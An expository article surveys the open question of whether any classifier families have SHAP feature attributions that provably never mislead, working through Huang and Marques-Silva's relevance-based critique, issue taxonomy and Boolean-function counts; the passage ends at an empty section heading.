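# Are there classifiers whose Shapley-value explanations provably never mislead?

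## What is the open question, and what must one know to follow it?

A Shapley-value explanation gives each input feature of a machine-learning model a number meant to show how much that feature mattered to a single prediction. For a model that predicts whether a borrower will default, income might get −0.3 and age +0.05. The method comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to divide what a group of players earns together. Researchers began using it to explain models around 2001, and it became very popular after 2017, when Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published a software package for it, SHAP. For most models the exact numbers take far too long to compute, so SHAP approximates them.

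In 2023, Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva showed that even when Shapley values are computed exactly rather than approximated, they can rank a feature that plays no part in a decision above one that settles it. They did not show that this happens for every model. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (September 2023; XAI stands for explainable AI), they respond to an objection they expect from critics, that their counterexamples are small and artificial. They answer that one counterexample is enough to refute a theory, and that they have arbitrarily many. They add that if the values do not always mislead, future work should identify the families of classifiers for which they provably never do, which at present is "an open research topic."

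Huang and Marques-Silva found the problem more or less by accident while checking the SHAP tool against exact Shapley values, as they recount in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), their first paper on the subject. Other researchers had just made this check feasible by finding a fast exact algorithm for a class of Boolean circuits that includes binary decision trees. The tool's ranking of the features almost never matched the exact ranking. Huang and Marques-Silva then wanted a standard independent of the tool, so they used logic to list, for each prediction, all the minimal sets of features that force it. Some features that appeared in none of these sets had non-zero exact Shapley values, and some that did appear had a value of exactly zero. Since the exact values themselves had this problem, approximating them more accurately would not solve it.

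Misleading explanations are most worrying when people act on them. Marques-Silva and Huang, in *Explainability is Not a Game* (2024), point to medical diagnosis, where a doctor who reads that a symptom had no bearing on the model's output may stop looking at that symptom. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), repeat a count of more than 34,000 citations for Lundberg and Lee's paper by May 2025, and they want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions that rest on the tool. A provably safe family of classifiers would reduce that work, because anyone whose model belonged to it could keep the exact scores. Anyone choosing a model for a sensitive use could also pick one from that family.

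### Classifiers, games and the Shapley value

A classifier works on a fixed list of features, numbered 1 to m, each with its own range of possible values. Every combination of values is a point in the feature space, and the classifier, written κ, assigns one class to each point. The literature leaves out constant classifiers, which give every point the same class, because they have nothing to explain. An instance is one point a = (a₁, …, aₘ) together with its class κ(a). Marques-Silva and Huang imagine a small college that predicts how many extra-curricular activities a student will take up from three features: whether she is an honours student, whether she comes from an urban household, and her field of study. One instance is an honours student from an urban household who studies science, together with the prediction that she will take up one activity. Each explanation discussed here concerns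 a single instance, not the classifier's overall behaviour.

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a value function v, a rule that gives each set of players, or coalition, a number called its worth. The Shapley value of player i is

Sv(i) = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is what i adds by joining S. The first is a weight, and it has a simple reading. Suppose the players enter a room one at a time, in an order drawn at random from the m! possible ones. The weight is the chance that i finds exactly the members of S already inside. So the Shapley value is the average amount a player adds on entering. With two players there are only two orders, and

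Sv(1) = ½ [ v({1}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v({1,2}) − v({2}) ].

The reason to prefer this average over others is Shapley's theorem that exactly one rule of division satisfies a short list of axioms. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) restates the theorem for SHAP. The axioms, as named in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), are as follows.

- Efficiency: the values of all players add up to v(N) − v(∅), the worth of the full set N less that of the empty one. (Game theorists normally set v(∅) to zero.)
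- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same value.
- Uninformativeness: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Additivity: if one adds two games together, each player's value in the sum is the sum of the player's two values.

Shapley values are unique only for a given game. A different value function has its own Shapley values, which are also unique and also satisfy the axioms, as Létoffé and colleagues stress. The axioms determine how to divide the worth among the features, but whoever applies them to a classifier must define what each set of features is worth. The dispute is about the usual definition.

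### The SHAP score

In the usual choice, the players are the features and the worth of a set S is the classifier's expected output when the features in S keep the values they have in the instance:

v(S) = E[ κ(x) | xᵢ = aᵢ for every i in S ].

The SHAP score of a feature is its exact Shapley value in this game. *Beyond Shapley* (2026), a paper on computing a variant of these scores, starts from the same definition. The definition averages outputs, so the classes have to be numbers, typically 1 for yes and 0 for no. The empty set is worth the average output over the whole feature space and the full set is worth the prediction κ(a), so by efficiency the scores add up to κ(a) minus the average output. A positive score means that the feature pushes the output up from the average, and a negative score means that the feature pushes it down.

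An expectation needs a probability distribution over inputs. Huang and Marques-Silva use the simplest one, in which every feature is independent of the others and uniform over its range. The worth of S is then the average class of all points that agree with the instance on S. When features depend on one another, there are two ways to average over the features outside S. One can condition on the known values, so that learning a person's height changes the expected weight, or one can draw the unknown features without regard to the known ones. The two methods give different scores, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* notes that only the second always gives a zero to a feature that cannot change the output. With independent inputs, both methods give the same scores, so such a feature always gets a zero.

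However, the axiom guarantees that zero only for a feature that makes no difference to the output at any point of the feature space. Most features of a trained model make a difference somewhere, but a person who wants one prediction explained wants to know whether a feature matters to that prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva quote a 2010 paper by Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, early advocates of the method, who describe the axiom as giving a contribution of 0 to a feature with no influence on the prediction. That description is correct if "influence" means influence at any input, but the axiom does not support it if "influence" means influence on the prediction being explained, which is how most readers will take it.

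### Abductive and contrastive explanations

To call a score misleading one needs an account of what mattered that does not itself use the score. Huang and Marques-Silva take theirs from logic. A set X of features is sufficient for a prediction if holding those features at their present values forces the prediction, whatever the others do:

for every point x, if xᵢ = aᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = κ(a).

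An abductive explanation is a sufficient set of features that stops being sufficient if any member is dropped. In Marques-Silva (2026), it answers a "Why?" question about the prediction, and one can always write it as a rule of the form "if these features have these values, then the class is c". An instance may have several abductive explanations, and they may differ in size, since the definition doesn't require the fewest possible features.

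A contrastive explanation explains why the classifier did not predict something else. It is a minimal set of features that one can change to get a different class while keeping all the others fixed.

Abductive and contrastive explanations determine each other. Every abductive explanation X must share a feature with every contrastive explanation Y. If they had no feature in common, one could change the features in Y and obtain a different class while keeping every feature in X fixed, so X would not force the prediction. Alexey Ignatiev and colleagues proved a stronger result in 2020, that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. This is called minimal hitting-set duality.

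One example is a small classifier from Huang and Marques-Silva's first paper. It has three yes/no features, and its output is x₂ when x₁ = 1 and x₃ when x₁ = 0. At the point (1,1,1) the class is 1. Fixing features 1 and 2 at these values guarantees class 1. Fixing features 2 and 3 does too, because the output is then 1 whether it equals x₂ or x₃. The abductive explanations are therefore {1,2} and {2,3}. Changing feature 2 alone, or features 1 and 3 together, gives class 0, so the contrastive explanations are {2} and {1,3}. Each abductive explanation shares at least one feature with each contrastive explanation.

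A feature is relevant to an instance if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation and irrelevant if it belongs to none. By the duality, using contrastive explanations instead gives the same relevant features. In the example, all three features are relevant at (1,1,1). At (1,0,1), where the class is 0, the only abductive explanation is {1,2}, so feature 3 is irrelevant.

Huang and Marques-Silva give two reasons for treating an irrelevant feature as unimportant. The first is Occam's razor. No irreducible rule for the prediction mentions the feature, so any rule that does mention it contains an unnecessary condition. The second reason concerns adversarial examples, which are altered inputs that receive a different class. They prove that a feature belongs to some minimal adversarial example, one in which every change is needed, exactly when it is relevant. Altering the prediction with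 as few changes as possible therefore never requires changing an irrelevant feature.

Relevance is also more robust than SHAP scores because it depends only on which points get the same class as the instance. Renumbering the classes doesn't change it, and neither does changing the probabilities of the inputs, as long as the set of possible inputs stays the same.

### A worked example: the AND of two inputs

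The smallest case in which the two accounts disagree has two yes/no features and the classifier κ(x₁, x₂) = x₁ AND x₂, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. The instance is (0,1), for which the classifier predicts 0.

Holding feature 1 at 0 forces the output to be 0, whatever the value of feature 2. Holding feature 2 at 1 does not fix the output, which then equals feature 1. So {1} is the only abductive explanation. It is also the only contrastive explanation, because changing feature 1 gives (1,1), which has class 1, while changing feature 2 gives (0,0), which still has class 0. Feature 1 is therefore relevant and feature 2 is irrelevant.

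For the scores one needs the worth of four sets under uniform inputs:

- v(∅) = 1/4, because one of the four points has output 1.
- v({1}) = 0, because feature 1 is now 0.
- v({2}) = 1/2, because the output equals feature 1, which is 1 half the time.
- v({1,2}) = 0, the prediction itself.

The two-player formula gives

Sv(1) = ½ (0 − 1/4) + ½ (0 − 1/2) = −3/8,

Sv(2) = ½ (1/2 − 1/4) + ½ (0 − 0) = +1/8.

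The scores add up to −1/4, the difference between the prediction, 0, and the average output, 1/4. The irrelevant feature has a score of 1/8, though one would logically expect zero. The ranking by absolute value is still right, since 3/8 is larger than 1/8, so a reader who looked only at the top feature would pick the correct one.

The error does not depend on the uniform distribution. Let feature 1 equal 1 with probability p and feature 2 equal 1 with probability q, independently, with p and q strictly between 0 and 1. The same steps give Sv(1) = −p(1 + q)/2 and Sv(2) = p(1 − q)/2. Sv(2) is never zero, so feature 2 still gets the wrong score, but Sv(1) is always larger in absolute value, so the order of the features remains correct.

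Feature 2's score of 1/8 is the average of its contributions over the two orders in which the features can be fixed. If feature 1 is fixed first, the output is already settled and feature 2 adds nothing. If feature 2 is fixed first, it raises the expected output from 1/4 to 1/2. The score therefore comes entirely from treating the value of feature 1 as unknown, although it is known in the instance. In *Explainability is Not a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang identify two causes of such misleading scores. The first, seen here, is that the formula counts all sets of fixed features, including those that leave the decisive one free. The second is that the classes enter the average as numbers. With two classes this does little harm, because giving them any other two distinct numbers multiplies every score by the same factor and preserves the order by absolute size. With three or more classes, renumbering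 can change that order, and even the numbers given to classes that the instance does not belong to can affect its scores.

The other three instances of the same classifier are worth setting beside this one.

| Instance | Prediction | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations | Score of feature 1 | Score of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | {1}, {2} | {1,2} | −1/8 | −1/8 |
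| (0,1) | 0 | {1} | {1} | −3/8 | +1/8 |
| (1,0) | 0 | {2} | {2} | +1/8 | −3/8 |
| (1,1) | 1 | {1,2} | {1}, {2} | +3/8 | +3/8 |

At (0,0) both features are relevant, and each has a score with absolute value 1/8. At (0,1) an irrelevant feature has a score with the same absolute value. Treating all scores below some cut-off as zero therefore doesn't solve the problem, because any cut-off that removed the irrelevant feature at (0,1) would also remove both relevant features at (0,0).

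The SHAP score has a reasonable defence in this example. The value of feature 2 affects how secure the prediction is. At (0,1) one change is enough to turn the output into 1, while at (0,0) it takes two. The plus sign on feature 2 fits this, since x₂ = 1 brings the instance closer to class 1. The 1/8 is therefore defensible as a measure of the push away from the average, but it is wrong to read it as showing that feature 2 is part of the reason for the 0, because feature 1 alone is the reason. Huang and Marques-Silva consider the general form of this defence, that attribution and relevance measure different things and need not agree. They reply with harder cases, in which the feature that decides the prediction has a score of exactly zero while irrelevant features do not, and say they cannot see what meaning of the scores would keep those from misleading people. Their reply seems right for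 the harder cases but is much less convincing for the AND, where the scores put the features in the correct order.

### Where the question stands

The question was still open two years after Huang and Marques-Silva raised it. In *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (September 2025), Marques-Silva and Ignatiev remark in passing that it is "unclear when Shapley values for XAI" can mislead, so they discourage any use of the existing definition. Their paper is about how to tell whether two decision trees compute the same function. Decision trees are among the easiest classifiers to analyse, so the paper would have been a natural place to mention a dividing line between safe and unsafe classifiers if one were known.

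No work from 2026 appears to answer the question. In April, Létoffé and colleagues reviewed the known failures and named no family of classifiers that avoids them. They have worked instead on replacing the value function, as in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025), so that the scores are correct for every classifier, and they list computing these corrected scores exactly as future work. In July, the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) still listed "misleading importance assignments under certain model structures" among the limitations of Shapley-based methods.

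The closest result to a general theorem addresses a neighbouring problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (May 2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can reflect the model, stay the same after retraining, and include every feature all at once. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed this instability under retraining. The theorem depends on correlated inputs and on comparisons between different trained models, whereas Huang and Marques-Silva's counterexamples arise with independent inputs and a single fixed classifier. Avoiding correlation and retraining would therefore not make a classifier safe in their sense.

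There is little sign that anyone has tried to answer the question directly. The researchers who posed it as a challenge to their critics then turned to correcting the score. Part of the difficulty may be that "mislead" can mean more than one thing. Létoffé and colleagues call scores misleading if an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score or a relevant feature gets a zero score. By that standard, the AND of two inputs fails because an irrelevant input gets a seemingly harmless score of 1/8. If the only requirement is that no irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one, the same classifier passes at all four of its instances.

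## What exactly would a guarantee have to say?

Whether the AND of two inputs passes depends on what "mislead" means, so proving a family of classifiers safe requires a definition first. Huang and Marques-Silva provide most of what that definition needs. In three papers from 2023, they number the ways a SHAP score can disagree with relevance, which they call issues. The first paper covers I1 to I4, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* treats I5 as a separate issue, and *Explainability is Not a Game* also includes I6 and I7.

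In the table, i is an irrelevant feature, j is a relevant one, and abs(i) is the absolute value of i's score. An issue occurs at an instance if at least one choice of features there meets the condition.

| Issue | Condition | In words | Other issues it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| I1 | Sv(i) ≠ 0 | An irrelevant feature gets some credit | none |
| I2 | abs(i) > abs(j) | An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | I1 |
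| I3 | Sv(j) = 0 | A relevant feature gets no credit | none |
| I4 | Sv(i) ≠ 0 and Sv(j) = 0 | I1 and I3 at the same instance | I1, I2, I3 |
| I5 | abs(i) > abs(k) for every other feature k | An irrelevant feature has the top score to itself | I1, I2 |
| I6 | Sv(i) × Sv(j) > 0 | An irrelevant and a relevant feature push the same way | I1 |
| I7 | abs(i) > abs(j) and Sv(i) × Sv(j) > 0 | An irrelevant feature pushes the same way as a relevant one, and harder | I1, I2, I6 |

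The last column follows from the conditions. I2 implies I1 because i's absolute score must be above zero to exceed j's. I4 implies I2 because any non-zero score exceeds zero in absolute value. I5 implies I2 because every instance of a non-constant classifier has at least one relevant feature, which the irrelevant one outranks. Every issue except I3 therefore implies I1.

All seven occur among the Boolean functions of four features, including I5, which may be the hardest to believe. Huang and Marques-Silva illustrate I5 with a classifier that outputs 1 when x₄ = 1 and exactly two of the first three features are 1. At (1,1,1,1) the output is 0, because all three are 1. Holding those three features at 1 guarantees output 0, and no other minimal set does, so feature 4 is irrelevant. Yet feature 4 scores about +0.17, while each of the first three scores about −0.12. Only three of the sixteen possible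 inputs have output 1, and all three have x₄ = 1, so learning that x₄ = 1 doubles the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8. Feature 4 gets its high score mostly from increases like this one, which occur when the first three features are not all known.

### From issues to guarantees

A classifier that never shows I1 or I3 shows none of the seven issues. The strict guarantee rules out both, so at every instance a feature's score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. Huang and Marques-Silva present the two halves of this guarantee as the least one should expect of scores that reflect explanations, and Létoffé and colleagues later made it a formal requirement for any value function used to explain models. With this guarantee, a reader could separate relevant from irrelevant features just by checking which scores are zero.

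The ranking guarantee excludes only I2, which also rules out I4, I5 and I7. Huang and Marques-Silva's own work gives good reason to use it. When they compared the SHAP tool with exact Shapley values in their first paper, they judged it by the order of the features rather than the exact values, because a human decision maker needs the order. They later searched published decision trees for I2. The AND of two inputs meets this guarantee, although it fails the strict one.

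But the ranking guarantee gives the reader an order without a cut-off, so someone who goes down the list can't tell where the relevant features end. It also guarantees nothing at an instance where every feature is relevant, since there is no irrelevant feature to rank below the others. The three-feature classifier from the previous section, whose output is x₂ when x₁ = 1 and x₃ when x₁ = 0, has such an instance at (1,1,1), where the scores are 0, 3/8 and 1/8. Feature 1 is relevant because it belongs to the abductive explanation {1,2}, but a reader who took its score of 0 to mean that it was irrelevant would ignore it.

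A weaker guarantee would be that the top feature is relevant, which is enough for someone who only means to follow up one lead. Ruling out I5 is not quite enough to ensure this, because I5 requires a single feature to be strictly ahead of all others. In a classifier from Huang and Marques-Silva, feature 1 is 0 or 1, and features 2 and 3 can each be 0, 1 or 2. The class is 1 if x₁ = 1, 2 if x₁ = 0 and the other two features are both 2, and 0 otherwise. At (1,2,2) feature 1 alone determines the class, yet its score is about 0.02, while features 2 and 3 tie at about 0.19. Because they tie, I5 does not occur, but a reader who picks either top feature will pick an irrelevant one. The guarantee should therefore be that at least one relevant feature has an absolute score as large as any other feature's. A reader worried about ties at the top needs the stronger guarantee that every feature with the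 highest absolute score is relevant.

The strict guarantee implies the ranking guarantee, which implies the weaker form of the top-feature guarantee. Only the strict guarantee rules out ties between a relevant and an irrelevant feature.

### What a theorem has to fix

These definitions are demanding because they cover every instance of every classifier in a family. The AND fails because it satisfies the strict guarantee at (0,0) and (1,1) but not at (0,1) or (1,0). A theorem about some instances could still be useful if people could tell whether it covered theirs. For example, the strict guarantee holds for the AND when limited to inputs with prediction 1, and anyone can see the prediction. A guarantee that held for 95% of instances would be less useful, because a person whose case fell in the other 5% would usually have no way of knowing.

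The input distribution matters too, and more for some failures than for others. Take the three-feature classifier at (1,1,1) again, and let features 1, 2 and 3 equal 1 with probabilities p, q and r, independently. Working through the formula gives

Sv(1) = (1 − p)(q − r)/2.

With uniform inputs, q equals r and the score is zero. If q differs even slightly from r, the score is nonzero and I3 disappears, although feature 1 is as relevant as before. The wrong score in the AND, however, remains for all probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. So a theorem proved for uniform inputs may not hold for other distributions, and a counterexample that relies on an exact zero may disappear when the probabilities change slightly.

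Scores and relevance should also refer to the same set of possible inputs. Létoffé and colleagues define a version of abductive explanations in which a set of features has to force the prediction only at points in a given sample, such as the training data, instead of everywhere in the feature space. A set can meet this weaker condition without meeting the original one, so a feature can be relevant under one version and irrelevant under the other.

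A guarantee must also specify which output it covers. Many classifiers compute a raw score, turn it into a class probability, and then into a class label. Suppose a points system gives 2 points for x₁ = 1 and 3 points for x₂ = 1, and predicts class 1 if the total exceeds 4, which is the AND function again. At (0,1), the Shapley values for the label are −3/8 for x₁ and +1/8 for x₂. Their order by absolute value is right, because x₁ = 0 alone determines the label and x₂ is irrelevant. For the total, the Shapley values are −1 and +3/2, so the irrelevant feature ranks first. A classifier can therefore pass the ranking guarantee for its label and still mislead someone who uses the Shapley values for the total to explain that label.

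One could instead judge the scores for the total by which features are relevant to the total. For numerical outputs, Létoffé and colleagues treat two values as the same if they differ by no more than a chosen tolerance δ. At (0,1) the total is 3. If δ is less than 2, keeping the total within δ of 3 requires holding both features fixed, so both are relevant. If δ is exactly 2, holding feature 2 fixed is enough, because the total is then 3 or 5, but holding feature 1 fixed is not, because the total can then fall to 0. Feature 2 is therefore the only relevant feature, which reverses the result for the label, where only feature 1 was relevant. A guarantee therefore has to specify the output and, if the output is numerical, the tolerance.

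Finally, a guarantee would have to specify whether features are ranked by absolute or signed scores. Methods that use SHAP to choose features for a model typically rank them by their average absolute scores, according to *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026). A signed ranking instead orders features by how far they push towards the predicted class. Létoffé and colleagues used both rankings when they compared the SHAP tool's scores with their own.

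Neither ranking is safer in general. In the four-feature example of I5, the prediction is 0 and feature 4 has a positive score, so the signed ranking correctly puts it last, while the absolute ranking puts it first. The opposite happens with the three-feature classifier at (1,1,1) when q is smaller than r and we add a fourth feature that the classifier ignores everywhere. Feature 1 is relevant but has a negative score, so it pushes away from the predicted class 1. The added feature scores zero, so the absolute ranking puts it last, but the signed ranking puts it above feature 1. A theorem about one ranking therefore does not carry over to the other.

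### Is relevance a fair test?

All of these guarantees use relevance as the standard for which features matter. Huang and Marques-Silva defend that standard on the ground that nobody needs an irrelevant feature to keep or change the predicted class.

Relevance can also be defined in other ways, for instance by counting only the abductive explanations with the fewest members. Take the classifier x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃) at (1,1,1). Its abductive explanations are {1} and {2,3}, so all three features are relevant, but if only the smallest explanation counts, features 2 and 3 become irrelevant. Huang and Marques-Silva point out that any feature that is irrelevant under their definition is also irrelevant under this alternative. Their counterexamples, most of which have only one explanation anyway, therefore still hold. But a family of classifiers that satisfies the strict guarantee under their definition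 might fail it under the alternative, because more features would have to score zero.

Relevance is also all or nothing. If we replace x₂ AND x₃ in that classifier with the AND of 99 features, all 100 features are relevant at the instance where every feature is 1. Yet fixing feature 1 alone forces the prediction, while the others force it only if all 99 are fixed together. Relevance gives no way to rank feature 1 against the rest, and neither does a guarantee built on it. SHAP scores could at least reflect the difference.

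The four-feature example shows another limitation. Marques-Silva and Huang anticipate that someone will defend the irrelevant feature's large score because its sign points away from the prediction. They answer in *Explainability is Not a Game* that the feature plays no part in changing the prediction either, and that other functions have irrelevant features whose scores have the same sign as those of the relevant ones. The second answer is good, since I7 can occur with both features pushing towards the predicted class. The first seems too quick. Changing x₃ from 1 to 0 changes the output to 1 only when x₄ is 1. Contrastive explanations list the features one has to change and leave out those that must stay the same for the change to work. Someone who wants a different decision might well want to know about x₄.

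The more general defence, which came up in the AND example, is that the scores measure something other than relevance. The irrelevant feature there got its whole score from a set of known features that left the class undetermined. Huang and Marques-Silva observe that this is always so, because learning another feature changes nothing once the known ones force the prediction. They count this as a fault. But those sets are the ones that matter to someone who wants to know how each feature's value moved the expected prediction along the way, and that person has no reason to expect a score of zero for an irrelevant feature.

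Huang and Marques-Silva reply with harder cases in their September 2023 report. The simplest has two yes/no features. The class is 3 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, the class is 4 if x₂ = 1 and 0 if x₂ = 0. At (1,1), feature 1 determines the class, so feature 2 is irrelevant. The average output is 2.5. Learning feature 1 first raises the expected output to 3, a gain of 1/2. Learning feature 2 first raises it to 3.5, and learning feature 1 afterwards lowers it to 3, a loss of 1/2. Feature 1's gain and loss cancel, so its score is zero, while feature 2's score is 1/2.

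These numbers have a meaning if the classes are quantities, such as the number of activities a student will take up. Learning feature 1 then changes the expectation by zero on average. But a reader who takes the zero to mean that feature 1 had no effect is still misled, because it had two effects of equal size in opposite directions. If the classes are only names, an average output of 2.5 is meaningless.

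Huang and Marques-Silva also dispute what advocates of the method have promised. Štrumbelj and Kononenko wrote in 2010 that the axioms ensure that any effect a feature has on the classifier's output shows up in its contribution. Huang and Marques-Silva note that the two never define "effect" or "influence", and argue that the claim is false on any ordinary meaning of those words. The example supports their argument, since feature 1 has an effect but its contribution is zero.

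So the reply succeeds against anyone who reads a zero as "unimportant" or the largest absolute score as "the main reason", which are the readings the method's advocates encouraged. It does not show that every non-zero score for an irrelevant feature misleads, and the score of 1/8 in the AND example remains defensible. A failure of the ranking guarantee, or a zero for a feature that settles the class, therefore seems much stronger evidence against a classifier than I1 alone.

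Relevance has the advantage of a long history outside this dispute. Huang and Marques-Silva take it from logic-based abduction, the formal study of reasoning from an observation to what would explain it, where researchers have used it since the 1990s. But Létoffé and colleagues mention a recent controversy over whether abductive explanations of classifiers are a case of logic-based abduction, and they argue that they are. The outcome would affect the name more than the substance, because the property of forcing a prediction is well defined either way.

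### Other ideas of an unimportant feature

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, think it is a mistake to look for one correct definition of an unimportant feature. They collect several definitions in use, work out when these coincide, and recommend judging each method by the definition it is meant to serve. They make the same point about fairness, where a protected attribute such as sex can be unimportant in different ways. One standard requires a model's predictions to be statistically independent of the attribute, and another requires that intervening to change the attribute would not change the predictions. It is worth checking whether any of their definitions would suit the explanation of a single prediction better than relevance does.

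The most demanding definition of an unimportant feature is that the model's output does not depend on it anywhere. With independent inputs, the axioms already give such a feature a zero, so I1 could never occur under this definition, but the definition does not cover features that matter somewhere. Raskutti and colleagues also have a local version, in which the output does not depend on the feature within some small neighbourhood of the input. This is too permissive for class labels with continuous features. Unless an input lies on the boundary between two classes, all sufficiently close inputs get the same label, so every feature counts as unimportant.

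Relevance falls between these extremes. Changing an irrelevant feature alone never changes the class, but the same can be true of a relevant feature. In the AND at (0,0), changing either feature alone leaves the class at 0, yet both features are relevant because changing them together gives 1.

Another candidate is redundancy. Zheng and Raskutti call a feature redundant if it adds nothing once all the others are known. In their example, X₂ is X₁ plus random noise, X₃ is X₂ plus noise, and the outcome Y is X₃ plus noise, with X₁ and every noise term having variance 1. They measure the value of a set of features by how much it reduces the squared error in predicting Y. This score describes a whole population, whereas a SHAP score describes a single prediction. Knowing X₃ reduces the error from 4 to 1, and adding X₁ and X₂ doesn't reduce it further. Their Shapley values are still 2/6 and 5/6,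 compared with 11/6 for X₃, because each can help when X₃ isn't yet known.

To fix this, Zheng and Raskutti take the smallest of a feature's contributions instead of the average. In the chain, this gives 0 for X₁, 0 for X₂ and 1 for X₃. They prove that the minimum is zero for the redundant features and no others, provided that a feature that adds nothing to some set also adds nothing to any larger set. Under standard assumptions about the causal structure of the data, their measure of predictive accuracy meets this condition.

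SHAP scores do not meet it. In the three-feature classifier at (1,1,1), feature 1 adds nothing to the empty set but adds 1/4 to the set {2}. Redundancy would also be a poor test for explanations of single predictions. In the AND classifier at (0,0), each feature is redundant once one knows the other, since either zero forces the output. Under a redundancy test, both features would count as unimportant, leaving nothing to explain the prediction.

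Causal definitions ask what would happen if one intervened to set a feature to a different value. They can give the opposite answer to definitions based on redundancy. In the chain, X₁ is redundant for predicting Y, yet raising X₁ would raise X₂, X₃ and Y in turn. Causal Shapley values accordingly define the worth of a set of features as the expected output after intervening to set those features to their present values. Raskutti and colleagues prove a one-way guarantee for these values. If intervening on a feature makes no difference to the worth of any set of the other features, the feature's causal Shapley value is zero.

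The condition has to cover every set of inputs. Consider a classifier that outputs 1 when exactly one of two yes/no inputs is 1. With uniform inputs, setting the first input to either value leaves the expected output at 1/2, so the first input seems to have no effect on its own. But its score at (1,1) is −1/4, because it determines the output once the second input is known.

The converse is not guaranteed, because a feature that makes a difference can still have a score of zero. It can add to the worth of some sets and subtract from the worth of others, so that the average is zero. Raskutti and colleagues do not claim that this is common in practice, but they know of no general condition that would prevent it. When the features are independent and do not cause one another, causal Shapley values are the same as SHAP scores, so the examples above show this cancellation. In the three-feature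 classifier at (1,1,1), feature 1 adds 1/4 to the worth of the set {2}, subtracts 1/4 from that of the set {3}, and makes no difference to the other two sets, so its score is zero.

Game theorists call a player who adds nothing to any coalition a null player. Huang and Marques-Silva show that a feature is irrelevant exactly when it is a null player in the game where a set of features is worth 1 if it forces the prediction and 0 otherwise. Contributions in that game can't cancel, because a set that forces the prediction still forces it after a feature is added. SHAP scores come from a different game, where a set's worth is an expected output, and a feature may be a null player in one game but not in the other.

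With two classes and independent inputs, all of whose values are possible, the two games are connected in one direction. Every feature that is a null player in the SHAP game is also irrelevant to the prediction. To see this, suppose a set of features that includes a null player forces the prediction. Removing the null player leaves the expected output unchanged, at 0 or 1. An average of zeros and ones can equal 0 or 1 only if all of them agree, so the remaining features also force the prediction. This argument fails with three classes. Suppose a classifier has a single feature that takes the values 0, 1 and 2, outputs that value as the class, and has an average output of 1. At the instance 1, learning the feature leaves the expected output at 1, so the feature is a null player in the SHAP game even though it alone determines the prediction.

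In a classifier with two classes, a relevant feature always makes some non-zero contribution, so it can score zero only if its contributions cancel out. Proving the strict guarantee for a family of such classifiers requires showing that a relevant feature's contributions never cancel out, and that an irrelevant feature's contributions either cancel out at every instance or are all zero.

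## Which Boolean classifiers and decision trees are ruled out?

For small classifiers, brute force can settle whether contributions cancel where they should. A classifier with two classes and four yes/no features has 16 possible inputs, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such classifiers. Huang and Marques-Silva checked all but the two constant ones, leaving 65,534. They tabulated each classifier's output for all 16 inputs and used each input in turn as the instance, for a total of 1,048,544 instances. For each instance, they computed the exact scores under uniform inputs and determined which features were relevant. Five features would give more than four billion classifiers, so they checked only a fraction of the larger classifiers, with similar results.

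The table uses the counts in *Explainability is Not a Game* and also includes an eighth issue, I8, in which every relevant feature has a score of zero and every irrelevant feature has a nonzero score.

| Issue | Functions with the issue | Share of functions | Functions without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| I1 (irrelevant feature, non-zero score) | 65,320 | 99.67% | 214 |
| I2 (irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one) | 40,448 | 61.72% | 25,086 |
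| I3 (relevant feature, zero score) | 7,800 | 11.90% | 57,734 |
| I4 (I1 and I3 together) | 2,592 | 3.96% | 62,942 |
| I5 (irrelevant feature alone at the top) | 1,248 | 1.90% | 64,286 |
| I6 (irrelevant and relevant feature, same sign) | 36,064 | 55.03% | 29,470 |
| I7 (I2 with the same sign) | 7,632 | 11.65% | 57,902 |
| I8 (all scores the wrong way round) | 0 | 0% | 65,534 |

A function counts as having an issue if the issue occurs at any of its 16 inputs, so the shares of instances are much smaller than the shares of functions. I2 occurs at 105,184 instances, about 10% of the total. Functions with I2 have it at 2.6 of their 16 inputs on average. I5 occurs at 1,664 instances, fewer than two in a thousand. I1 is far more common, with 781,696 cases of an irrelevant feature getting a non-zero score, or about three for every four instances.

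The last column shows how many functions could belong to a safe family. The ranking guarantee holds for 25,086 functions, or 38% of the total. The strict guarantee holds for at most 214, and may hold for fewer because it also requires the absence of I3.

Across all Boolean functions, the issues occur equally often at predictions of 0 and 1, because swapping a function's two outputs reverses the sign of every score but doesn't change which features are relevant. A single function can still have issues at only one of the two predictions, as the AND of two inputs does.

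These shares give every function equal weight, and trained models are not random draws from the list, so 62% is not the chance that a real model misranks its features. But some of the functions that fail are ordinary. Suppose a lender accepts applicants who have both income and savings, or both a guarantor and collateral. With the features in that order, the rule is (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄). An applicant who has only collateral, (0,0,0,1), is rejected. Guaranteeing that rejection requires only the missing guarantor and either the missing income or the missing savings, so the abductive explanations are {1,3} and {2,3}. Collateral appears in neither, so it is irrelevant. The scores are −19/192 for income, −19/192 for savings, −67/192 for the guarantor and +21/192 for collateral, which therefore ranks above both income and savings in absolute value even though they are relevant.

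### How an irrelevant feature reaches the top

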